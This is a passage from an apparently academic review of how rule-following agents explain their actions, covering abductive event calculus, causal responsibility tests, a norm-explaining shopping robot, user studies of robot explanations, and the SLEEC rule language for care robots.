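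Van Berkel and Straßer's *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* uses input/output logic to model dialogues in which someone asks why one duty applies despite a conflicting one. It distinguishes successful, semi-successful and unsuccessful dialogues. *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024) treats norms as soft constraints, which an agent may break if it has to, and proves that every obligation or prohibition its method derives has an explanation.

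People may also ask for the reason behind a norm. Van der Torre gives the example of a park where bicycles are forbidden because they count as vehicles, which the park bans. If someone then asks why vehicles are banned, the answer is the goal of the ban, road safety. A program can give this second answer only if somebody has recorded the goal.

### From an outcome back to events

Shanahan's abductive event calculus uses the event calculus to reason backwards from an outcome. Given rules about what events do, a program searches for events that would have produced the outcome. If the user is on the floor at minute 10 and the record contains no fall, the program can assume that one happened before then. It returns a list of assumed events with constraints on their order.

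As in Kowalski and Satoh's system, the same search can also produce a plan if the outcome is a goal. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) uses the term "event abduction" when the outcome has already occurred, whether or not anyone wanted it.

In Shanahan's example, a chemical plant is safe once its tank is empty and its temperature is low. Before anyone can drain the tank, the pressure must be normal, which requires either turning off the boiler or opening a valve. When asked how the plant became safe, the program finds two explanations, one for each way of lowering the pressure.

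This program could explain states, such as why the tank was empty, but not actions, such as why someone drained it. Lloyd and Lewis (2026), in *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, trace this to two restrictions. The program did not accept an event as the thing to be explained, and its rules could not directly express that one action depends on another. In earlier work, they used ordinary rules to define when an action happens, but this made the program incomplete.

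Their new version lets the designer list preconditions for each action, which can be fluents or other actions. To explain why an action happened at time T, the program does the following:

1. It looks up the action's preconditions.
2. For each fluent, it sets itself the goal of showing that the fluent held at some time before T. For each prior action, the goal is to show that the action happened before T.
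3. It tries to achieve these goals, assuming further events if necessary.
4. It makes sure that the action does not coincide with an event it has already assumed.
5. Only then does it assume that the action happened, unless the action is already on its list.

Lloyd and Lewis tested this by adding two actions to the chemical plant. Someone celebrates once the plant is safe, and sleeps after celebrating.

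| To be explained | Explanations found |
|---|---|
| the plant is safe | two: someone turned off the boiler, or someone opened the valve |
| someone celebrates | three: the same two, or the celebration happened by itself |
| someone sleeps | four: the same two followed by a celebration, a celebration alone, or the sleep happened by itself |

The test shows that the program can now explain actions and can still explain states. The printed output is slightly wrong, however, because the two long explanations of sleep include no ordering constraint on the time of the celebration. Read literally, they would allow someone to celebrate before the plant was safe.

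The explanations in which an action happens by itself also conflict with Lloyd and Lewis's statement that the program introduces an action only after its preconditions are established. Lloyd and Lewis consider such explanations useful because people sometimes act for no visible reason. But the same kind of explanation can be given for both celebrating and sleeping, and we learn nothing about either from it.

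### "Why was I sanctioned?"

Lloyd and Lewis developed the method for agents that need to learn from people's reactions. A sanction may follow a violation, but it may also come from a misunderstanding, bias or revenge, so an agent that assumes every sanction is deserved will infer rules that do not exist.

Their scenario concerns residents who are supposed to bring in their empty bins after the rubbish collection. Following Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms, they represent the norm by the expectations that most residents bring in their bins and that people think residents ought to. The sanction, which could range from a disapproving look to a fine, is a norm with two expectations of its own. Its preconditions are these two expectations, the expectation that residents ought to bring in their bins, and the fact that the rubbish has been collected.

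When asked why the sanction happened, the program gives two explanations:

- The resident put the bin out, the rubbish was collected, and the sanction followed.
- The sanction happened by itself.

Lloyd and Lewis interpret the first as a sanction for leaving the bin out and the second as a sanction without justification, which could prompt an agent to look for a rule it does not know about.

But the first explanation does not mention the violation. A reader has to infer it from the list, which has no event of bringing the bin in. The printed preconditions for a sanction also leave out the violation, so unless another rule prevents it, a resident who brought the bin in on time and was sanctioned by mistake could get the same explanation. Making "the bin is still out" a precondition would be safer, because the explanation would then include what the resident did wrong.

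The scenario has a single agent with complete information and expectations that never change, so it cannot represent a resident who broke the norm while believing that they had complied. The program does not choose between its explanations or add one to its record of events. If it finds no explanation, it cannot revise its rules. Lloyd and Lewis point out that the missing cause may be something the designer never thought to represent.

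### Four questions about a harmful choice

*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extends the event calculus to trace responsibility. Its model includes omissions, since we can blame someone for failing to rescue a drowning child. In the model, an agent omits an action only if it could have performed it.

The model distinguishes between effects on automatic events, which happen whenever their preconditions hold, and effects on someone's choice:

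| | Automatic event | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| An event helps to bring it about | causes | enables |
| An event stops it | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enables Pat's choice. Similarly, the robot's call enables the paramedics to come but does not cause them to, because they decide whether to come.

Once the program has found such a link between a choice and an outcome, it asks four questions about what else could have happened:

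| Property | Question | If yes, responsibility tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If the agent had chosen otherwise and all else had stayed the same, would the outcome have been absent? | increase |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to bring about the outcome? | increase |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, would the outcome have happened whatever anyone did? | decrease |
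| Elicited necessity | After this choice, was the outcome unavoidable whatever anyone did? | increase |

A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off, makes a fire unavoidable. A cook who leaves expecting the next baker to turn it off does not make a fire unavoidable, even if the baker never arrives. Both start the same chain of events, but the first cook seems much more to blame.

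To answer the questions, the program simulates the alternatives. In one example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves the driver to safety and calls for help. The driver recovers fully. The program considers what would have happened if Paul had not called:

| Paul's choices | Result |
|---|---|
| first aid, safety, call | full recovery |
| first aid, safety, no call, no muscle rehabilitation | partial recovery |
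| first aid, safety, no call, muscle rehabilitation | full recovery |

To test counterfactual validity, the program changes only the choice in question and adds no new actions, so it compares the first two rows. The comparison shows that full recovery depended on the call. The third row shows that the call was not crucial, because rehabilitation would also have worked. The second row shows that full recovery was not extrinsically necessary. However, the call made full recovery unavoidable, because nothing Paul could do afterwards would have prevented it.

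These definitions can also show why an excuse fails. Berreby and colleagues describe a gang member who commits a murder and says that another member would otherwise have done it. They treat this as a case where necessity may not excuse the killer. But by their own formal definition, the death was not extrinsically necessary if the other member could have refused.

The method requires a list of everything each agent could have done, and the number of simulations can double with each additional choice. It also does not specify how to handle an outcome that has more causes than were necessary to produce it.

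### When two causes are each enough

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) deals with such cases. In its example, one factory makes speakers and another makes medicines, and the plant that treats the medicine factory's wastewater is broken. Waste from either factory is enough to pollute a lake so badly that a village loses its drinking water.

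Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. If both factories start production together, the village would still have lost its water if only one had started, so the test implies that neither factory caused the harm. It gives the same result if the speaker factory starts first.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which the legal scholar Richard Wright introduced in 1985. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual earlier conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition.

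| Start of production | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| both together | neither factory | both factories |
| speaker factory first | neither factory | speaker factory only |

The program finds the causes by working backwards from the harm. The village lost its water because the water plant failed, and the plant failed because pollution in the lake was too high. The pollution came from a wastewater discharge, which production at either factory could trigger. If the speaker factory starts first, the lake is already too polluted when the medicine factory's waste arrives. The second discharge changes nothing, so no causal chain connects the medicine factory to the harm.

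The program can therefore handle simultaneous actions and surplus causes, which the 2018 model left open. Sarmiento and colleagues also prove that the program is sound and complete for conditions in a standard form without redundant parts, meaning that it identifies an event as a cause exactly when their definition does. The proof does not show that the definition itself is right. The definition assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that the same actions in the same circumstances always have the same effects. It does not yet cover prevention, which the 2018 model does.

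The program does not assign blame. Sarmiento and colleagues follow Wright in treating causation as a question of fact, separate from whether the conduct was wrongful and whether other causes reduce liability. Both factories may have caused the harm, but one was making medicines that patients needed to survive, which may affect how we judge its decision.

*AUDITA* (2026), which concerns harm in systems of several autonomous agents, connects the NESS test with a measure of shared responsibility. In models where additional actions can never undo the harm, an event is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to a smallest group of events whose joint removal would have avoided the harm. Each event in such a group of n has a degree of responsibility of 1/n. Factories that start together each have a degree of 1/2, because stopping only one would not have saved the water supply.

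The NESS test has its own difficulties. In an example from *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), an assassin shoots someone whom a second assassin's bullet would otherwise have killed. If the first assassin had held fire, that would have let the second bullet hit the victim, so following the chain of NESS causes would make holding fire a cause of the death. The paper discusses a stricter test that also requires the choice to make a difference to how the outcome came about. The stricter test matters for models that treat omissions as events, because without it they could count both calling and not calling as causes of the same harm.

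### What a program must know, and how it chooses

| Method | What the designer or record must supply | How it deals with several explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentation | facts, norms and priorities | accepts the arguments that survive attack, and may prefer minimal or stable explanations |
| Abduction | the outcome, the initial state, and the effects and preconditions of actions | Lloyd and Lewis's program lists them without choosing |
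| Causal tests | the full history of events and what triggers them, plus the available choices for the four questions | lists every cause and leaves the weighing to a later judgement |

Argumentation is the most selective, but only because someone has already ranked the norms or principles. If nobody has ranked two conflicting norms, the program may find several acceptable sets of arguments, each with a good explanation. Abduction needs the least complete record of events, so it leaves more possibilities open. Lloyd and Lewis mention likelihood, simplicity and coherence as ways to choose between them, but these can lead to different choices. For example, the simplest explanation is that a sanction happened by itself, but this is often a poor explanation.

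The causal tests assume that the history is known. If part of it comes from abduction, their results can depend on which explanation the program selected. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) connects the NESS test with argumentation, which may help when people dispute what caused an outcome.

Suppose the carer finds the user unconscious on the floor at minute 20, and the robot has neither recorded a fall nor called. If the fall happened at minute 1, the robot missed its four-minute deadline, and the delay may have worsened the injury. If it happened at minute 19, the robot still had time to call. Both histories explain what the carer found, so the program should test each and label the fall as an assumption. Lloyd and Lewis plan to keep assumed events separate from observed ones so that an agent can revise the assumptions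 later.

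## Answering "why did you not?" in terms of rules

A shopping robot comes home with a pair of glasses, and its owner asks why it did not also bring the watch. The methods in the previous section work backwards from something that happened, but the owner is asking about something that did not. The program therefore needs a contrastive explanation, based on a trip on which the robot did bring the watch.

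Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a program that answers "why did you not?" in English for an agent with explicit rules. In their example, a shop sells one pair of glasses and one watch. The owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It can pick items up, put them down, buy them and leave. It could also walk out without paying, but it has a rule against that.

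### Rules that count their violations

The rules are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Time passes in steps:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gp | p is true now and always will be |
| Fp | p is true now or eventually will be |
| Xp | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true |

This F is unrelated to the F for "forbidden" in standard deontic logic. The logic has no operator for obligation, so the robot "must" follow a formula only in the sense that breaking it incurs a penalty.

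To define this cost, Kasenberg and colleagues extend the logic to a violation enumeration language (VEL), whose formulas can refer to objects. A variable in angle brackets tells the planner to count the objects that break the rule. The robot has two rules:

1. ⟨o⟩ G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. ⟨o⟩ F(leave ∧ holding(o))

Rule 1 forbids the robot from leaving with an object it has not bought, and rule 2 requires it to leave with every object. The penalty for breaking a rule is the number of objects for which the formula after the brackets is false, so stealing two items carries twice the penalty of stealing one.

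Counting violations matters most when the robot is going to break a rule anyway. If rule 1 began with ∀o ("for every object o") instead of ⟨o⟩, it would only be true or false. A robot that was already stealing the glasses could then take the watch too without making the violation worse. With ⟨o⟩, the second theft counts as another violation, so the robot still has a reason to steal as little as possible.

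Each rule also has a weight and a priority. If two rules have the same priority, the robot multiplies each cost by the rule's weight and adds the results, so it can trade one rule off against the other. It makes no trade-offs between priority levels: no number of violations at a lower level can justify one at a higher level. Rule 1 has priority 1 and rule 2 has priority 0, which gives these costs:

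| What the robot does | Cost under rule 1 (theft) | Cost under rule 2 (items not brought) |
|---|---|---|
| buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| buys the watch and leaves with both items | 1 | 0 |
| leaves with both items without paying | 2 | 0 |

The robot first compares how much each option violates rule 1. Buying only the glasses scores 0 and leaving with both items after paying for one scores 1, so the robot prefers to buy only the glasses, even though the owner gets no watch. Rule 2 then eliminates leaving with nothing. Buying only the glasses and buying only the watch tie, so the robot has no reason under these rules to prefer either.

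If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, buying the glasses honestly would also tie with stealing one item. A designer could prevent this by giving rule 1 a very large weight, but that weight would have to exceed the combined weight of all possible violations of less important rules. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) points out that the designer may not know in advance how many objects there will be.

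The nurse-scheduling program that Merhout and Inclezan published in July 2026 uses penalty points without priority levels. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. If the program minimises the total, it will leave a night shift two nurses short (7 points) rather than ignore three preferences (9 points). A hard constraint rules out shifts with no nurses at all, but a hospital might want to give safe staffing a higher priority level than preferences.

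### Four answers to a "why" question

The program also represents the owner's question as a formula. "Why ψ?" asks why the robot acted in such a way that ψ was true. To answer it, the program takes these steps:

1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, the question has a false premise, and the program corrects it.
2. It checks whether the robot could have made ψ false. If not, it answers that the alternative was impossible.
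3. Otherwise, it adds ¬ψ to the robot's rules at a priority above all the others and plans again. The result is the best course of action in which ψ is false.
4. It compares the costs of this alternative with those of what the robot did.

Each of the four possible results leads to a different kind of answer:

| Question | Result | Answer, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | false premise | I bought the glasses. |
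| Why didn't you buy everything? | no alternative | That was impossible. |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | equally good alternative | I could have avoided it without breaking a more important rule. |
| Why didn't you leave with everything? | worse alternative | I could have, but I would have broken a more important rule. |

If the owner asks for details after the last answer, the program can describe the alternative trip, on which the robot picks up both items, buys the watch and leaves. It can add that the robot would thereby have stolen the glasses, and that this is worse than coming home without the watch.

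Using the best alternative keeps the comparison fair, because almost any behaviour would look good next to a trip on which the robot stole both items.

The answer about impossibility is less helpful, because it does not mention that the robot had too little money. In their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the program does not try to find out what made the alternative impossible. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) instead explains a robot's choice by what would have had to be different for it to choose otherwise. In its example, a robot ends a task because the user's frustration level is 0.8, and would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. With this approach, the shopping robot would answer that it could have bought both items if it had had more money.

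The fixed wording can also be wrong. Suppose the owner asks why the robot bought anything. The best alternative is to leave with nothing, which is worse than what the robot did because it breaks rule 2 for two items instead of one. The program uses the phrase about "more important rules" for every worse alternative, but this one only breaks the same rule one more time than the robot did.

The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its surroundings work, that the effect of each action is certain, and that the robot has found the best plan. The program therefore never checks whether the alternative was better and cannot report a mistake. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of rules.

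For a sceptical owner, the program can compute the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. If a robot with no money picks up an item and leaves, three facts about the end of the trip are enough: the robot has left, is holding the item and has not bought it. The English answers do not yet include these facts.

### From a formula to an English sentence

Verbalising a proof mostly means deciding which steps to leave out. Here the program has to turn single formulas into sentences that people would actually say. Kasenberg and colleagues show how it converts the rule against shoplifting:

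1. It replaces the counted variable with "for every": ∀o G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).
2. It moves the negation to the front: ¬∃o F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)). "For every object, it is always false that" becomes "there is no object for which it is eventually true that".
3. It turns the three joined conditions into a clause: "I eventually leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought".
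4. It replaces the variable with a phrase, here "any thing".
5. It drops "eventually", which English speakers usually leave unsaid, and applies the negation to the main verb.

When the owner asks about the rules, the program adds "must" and answers, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

Step 3 is the hardest because the formula does not determine which condition should supply the main verb. The program puts conditions without a negation first, starting with the robot's actions. So "leave" becomes the main verb, "holding" goes into a "while" clause, and "not bought" goes into a "which" clause. A different order could produce a sentence like "I have not bought the thing while leaving the store".

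Step 1 loses information. In English, rule 2 becomes "I must leave the store while holding everything", which seems all or nothing. An owner who took it literally might expect a robot that cannot get both items to have no reason to get one. Kasenberg and colleagues considered wording that would convey the counting, but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex.

The program can convert only a small part of the language. A formula must have a single G or F, applied to a list of conditions joined by "and". Individual conditions and the whole list can be negated, but at least one condition must be positive. Each condition can involve at most one unspecified object, and someone must supply an English phrase for it.

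These limits exclude the care robot's floor rule, even without its exception for refusals. If each step lasts a minute, the rule could be:

- G(fall → (call ∨ Xcall ∨ XXcall ∨ XXXcall ∨ XXXXcall))

The planner could use this formula because four minutes without a call are enough to show that the robot has broken it. But the formula contains "or" and a second temporal operator, so the program cannot translate it into English. Kasenberg and colleagues expect that "or" would be fairly easy to add and that complex combinations of temporal operators would be much harder.

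Questions must also be translated, from English into logic, and a small error can change their meaning. The 2020 paper prints the formula for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" as "Why ∀x G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x))?". This means "Why did you leave with nothing?", which falsely assumes that the robot left with nothing. The formula should begin with ∃x, since the owner is asking about some item that the robot did not bring. The paper gives the right answer to the English question, but a program given the printed formula would reply that the robot had left with the glasses.

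### Changing the rules in conversation

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, extended the system so that the owner can also change the rules:

| Owner's words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "You must …" or "You must not …" | adds a rule |
| "You don't have to …" | removes a requirement |
| "You may …" | removes a prohibition |
| "Suppose …" | lets the owner explore a change without making it |
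| "Make it so" | makes the supposed change real |

For example, the owner can ask the robot to suppose that it did not have to bring everything. The robot replies that it would then have left the store without doing anything else, and would have broken no rules. The owner learns, before changing any rules, that rule 2 was the robot's only reason to buy anything. If the owner then says "Make it so", the new rules take effect, but the robot's past actions do not change.

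A new rule also changes the robot's account of the past. If the owner tells the robot after the trip that it must not leave the store, and then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes leaving the store in its answer, even though that rule did not exist when it left. To explain why the robot acted as it did, the program would need to record when each rule came into force, as the event calculus can.

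"You may" expresses permission only in the simplest sense, the absence of a prohibition. The owner can remove a rule only by specifying it exactly, so "You may take the watch without paying" cannot create an exception to the general rule against theft.

A new rule also takes priority over all the older ones. Suppose the robot starts with only the rule against theft, and the owner gives it enough money for one item and says, "You must leave the store while holding everything." The new rule outranks the old one, so the best plan is now to steal an item. To guard against malicious users, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted people should be able to remove rules and that some moral rules should be impossible to remove. Neither measure would help here, because the robot would break the rule against theft without anyone removing it. They also suggest that the robot could describe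 what it would do if the new rule had various priorities and ask the user to choose the best, which would at least warn an honest owner.

### What 89 readers thought of the answers

To evaluate the explanations, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited people online and had each of them read five short dialogues with the robot. They analysed the ratings of 89 participants. Each participant saw one of three versions:

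- The full version contained the program's own answers, including the replies to follow-up questions.
- The vague version gave only general answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules.
- The literal version had the same content as the full one, but translated the formulas word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. In the table, F compares the differences between the groups with the variation within them, so a larger value indicates a clearer effect.

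| Statement, in short | F(2, 86) | Full against vague | Full against literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 14.26 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 16.82 | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | 5.70 | p = .060 | p = .004 |

The full version did better on both statements about understanding. It also earned more trust than the literal version, but its advantage over the vague version was not statistically significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless treats the trust hypothesis as confirmed against both. The 2020 paper corrects this, reporting a gain in trust over only one of them. It also warns that the study does not support the explanation algorithm itself, because the versions differed mainly in wording.

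The full version was also longer than the vague one and included follow-up questions, so people may simply have preferred more information.

A larger problem is that participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. Someone can feel sure they know how a robot makes decisions and still predict the next one wrongly. A better test would describe a new situation, such as a shop with three items and money for two, and ask what the robot would do. Participants who had taken "I must leave the store while holding everything" literally might fail it. Participants also read other people's questions instead of asking their own, so the study did not test whether the system could answer the questions they would have asked.

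### Answers from the record of a run

A different kind of program looks up the reason in a record of the agent's processing. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues did this in *The "Why did you do that?" Button* for agents written in Gwendolen, a programming language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and intentions. An intention is a goal the agent is pursuing, together with the steps it has yet to carry out. The programmer writes plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps.

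While the agent runs, the system stores a trace of events such as forming an intention, finding that a plan's condition is satisfied, choosing a plan and performing an action. To explain an action, it works backwards:

1. The agent performed the action because it had chosen a plan that included it.
2. It chose the plan because the triggering event had occurred and it believed that the plan's condition was satisfied.
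3. It held that belief because of something it perceived, an earlier plan, or information it had from the start.

The chain could continue back to the start of the run, so the system shows only the first few links, and the reader can click on a belief to see where it came from. A dictionary written for each application gives every predicate an English phrase. For example, state(X) becomes "the robot is in state X". Such a dictionary takes much less work than Kasenberg and colleagues' grammar, but the text can be clumsy. One explanation for an aircraft that inspects oil rigs displayed variable values separately instead of putting them into the sentence.

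A trace is a good way to check whether a stated reason is the real one. If the care robot mistakes a coat for a fallen user, a technician could follow the trace from the call back to the false belief, and from there to the camera. Kasenberg and colleagues' program could not reveal this mistake, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the world are correct.

Koeman and colleagues' prototype answers "why" but not "why not". Even if it did, an owner might not accept the answer as a reason. When several plans are applicable, Gwendolen by default chooses the one that comes first in the program's text, so the true answer to "why didn't you use the other plan?" might be that the programmer wrote it further down. The plans also contain no norms unless the programmer writes them in. The developers of the inspection aircraft confirmed that the explanations would be useful to their users,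 but no users had tested them.

### Comparing with the right alternative

In work for a 2026 conference, Michael Winikoff added "why this instead of that?" questions to agents of the same general type. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, starts from a full explanation, which lists the agent's relevant goals, beliefs and preferences, and removes whatever does not help to distinguish the two options. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.)

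In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two of those parts, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

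Winikoff also generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew as the full ones got longer.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

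Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

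When participants chose directly between the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which was probably what readers wanted to know. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the alternative they have in mind. Kasenberg and colleagues' program instead chooses the alternative that best satisfies the robot's rules, which may not be the one the owner was thinking of.

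These explanations concerned goals and preferences. An explanation that cites a rule against theft might affect people differently, because it also indicates how the robot will behave in other shops.

### "I must not" and "I cannot"

Often a robot has two reasons for not doing something: it would be wrong, and the robot is unable to do it. In a 2025 experiment, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which reason they wanted to hear. Participants watched videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot refused in four different ways, and participants chose the refusal they preferred. There were 97 participants, and each made three choices:

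| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| it would be wrong | 132 |
| it would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| the robot would probably fail | 13 |
| none | 20 |

Participants wanted the moral reason in 258 of 291 choices. How wrong or difficult the action was made no difference to their preferences. Some thought that adding the practical reason would discourage similar requests, while others objected that the robot's throwing ability should not decide the matter.

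This is a problem for Kasenberg and colleagues' program, which checks whether an alternative was possible before it checks the rules. Suppose the watch was locked in a case and the owner asks why the robot didn't steal it. The program would answer only that this was impossible, which suggests that the robot would have stolen it if it could. In Hanson and colleagues' experiment, people chose a refusal of this kind less than 5% of the time. The program could instead check whether the alternative would also have broken a rule and, if so, give both reasons.

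The experiment is a limited guide to what robots should say. Participants already knew what the robot could do, so they learned little from the practical reason. They also considered even the mildest request wrong, and they chose what they liked to hear rather than what helped them understand the robot. The robot in the experiment was refusing a command, whereas the shopping robot is explaining something it has already done.

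*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* covers the harder case in which a robot must violate one norm to uphold another. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, justifications that named the norms and values behind the action reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations that only gave its causes. This was true even for people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. They still blamed it for that choice, but credited it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

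This is a good reason for a robot to mention its norms if it uses them to make decisions. But a robot could probably regain trust just as well by citing a norm it had never used.

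## Rules that lawyers, ethicists and users can write and check

The shopping robot's rule about bringing every item lost part of its meaning in translation from a formula to English. A controlled language avoids this loss because people write the rule in English from the start. It is a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has one formal meaning, so a lawyer can read the same text that the robot's software uses. If the robot has to explain itself, it can quote the rule as written.

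The SLEEC language lets lawyers, ethicists and users write and check rules for robots and other autonomous agents. Its name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it expresses. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, as they describe in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). These experts strongly preferred it to the alternatives, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

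### When, then, within, unless

A SLEEC specification starts with a list of what the agent can perceive and do. An event, such as a smoke alarm or a phone call, happens at an instant. A measure, such as the temperature, is a value the agent can look up at any time. By convention, events start with a capital letter and measures with a lowercase one.

The rules then use these names. Here is one for a drone that films fires:

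- when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome

If someone is nearby when the drone starts filming, it must warn them with its alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must fly home. The word "otherwise" introduces a contrary-to-duty obligation, and "unless" introduces an exception, so the language distinguishes violations from exceptions, as defeasible deontic logic does. A prohibition always needs a time limit, because a plain "not GoHome" would forbid the drone from ever returning.

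Measures also make exceptions easy to apply, because a measure always has a value that the robot can look up. But somebody has to build a component that always returns a value, even when the user's wishes are unclear.

### How to read a chain of exceptions

In ordinary English, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this is not part of the sentence's meaning, because a speaker can add "but if she is in Rome, she may still attend remotely" without contradiction. They therefore translate "unless" into classical logic as a one-way conditional, and let the words "in which case" supply the rest:

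- φ unless ψ: ¬ψ → φ
- φ unless ψ, in which case χ: (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

Someone who writes "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" probably means to forbid opening them when the user is undressed. Under this translation, the sentence neither requires nor forbids opening them in that case. The author has to add the prohibition, and can easily miss the need for it.

In their main example, a nursing-home robot must open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it must keep them closed and say why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them after all. Let a stand for "the user asks", d for "the user is dressed" and h for "the user is highly distressed". The duties are o (to open the curtains), n (not to open them) and s (to say why). The rule becomes three conditionals:

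- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

In general, an exception in the chain counts only if all the earlier conditions are also true. For conditions C₀ to Cₙ and matching duties O₀ to Oₙ, duty Oᵢ applies when C₀ to Cᵢ are true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false. The last duty, Oₙ, applies when all the conditions are true.

Other publications on the language seem to read such chains differently. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this rule for the drone:

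- when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35

A loud alarm next to a person is antisocial, so the drone should go home instead of sounding one. Above 35 °C there is probably a fire, so the drone may film without restriction. Interpretations of the rule differ when it is 40 °C and nobody is nearby. According to Getir Yaman and colleagues, no response is required above 35 °C, and the general description of exceptions by Calinescu and colleagues gives the same result. Under the translation by Troquard and colleagues, the heat matters only if a person is nearby, so the drone must sound its alarm. They mention the other way of grouping the exceptions as a possible alternative. The language has curly brackets for showing what an exception applies to, and they are worth using in long rules.

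The classical translation leaves out deadlines and represents duties as plain letters. Because the letters o and n are unrelated, a robot can have both duties without contradiction, as it can when duties are represented as fluents. A designer who wants the program to detect the clash has to add ¬(o ∧ n).

Troquard and colleagues also examine how hard it is to reason with such rules. The translation of a rule is at most quadratically longer than the rule. Deciding whether a set of rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, even if every condition and duty is a single letter or its negation. This is because a rule can express any statement of the form p ∨ q ∨ r, as "if ¬p then r, unless q", so rule sets can encode a standard hard problem. The task becomes easy if every condition is a negated letter and every duty an unnegated one, but few useful rule sets have this form.

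This result matters more for checking a design than for running a robot. If the conditions mention only measures and all the measures have values, the program only has to find the one line of each rule that applies.

### Five stages for a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues organise the work of turning norms into a robot's behaviour into five stages:

1. The developers list the robot's relevant capabilities, such as a camera that can detect a fall.
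2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others write the rules.
3. A program checks the rules for faults.
4. The developers build the rules into the robot, through its training data and through guardrails.
5. A program verifies a model of the robot against the rules.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. If that does not help, the team cancels the project. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it keeps a harmful robot out of use.

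The second stage moves from abstract values to rules by way of proxies. For example, the team takes respect for the user's autonomy as a principle, chooses obtaining assent as its proxy, and maps that to a capability, speech recognition, which supplies the measure humanAssents. For the prototype care robot, this stage produced three rules:

| Rule | when | then | unless | then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
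| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | – | – |
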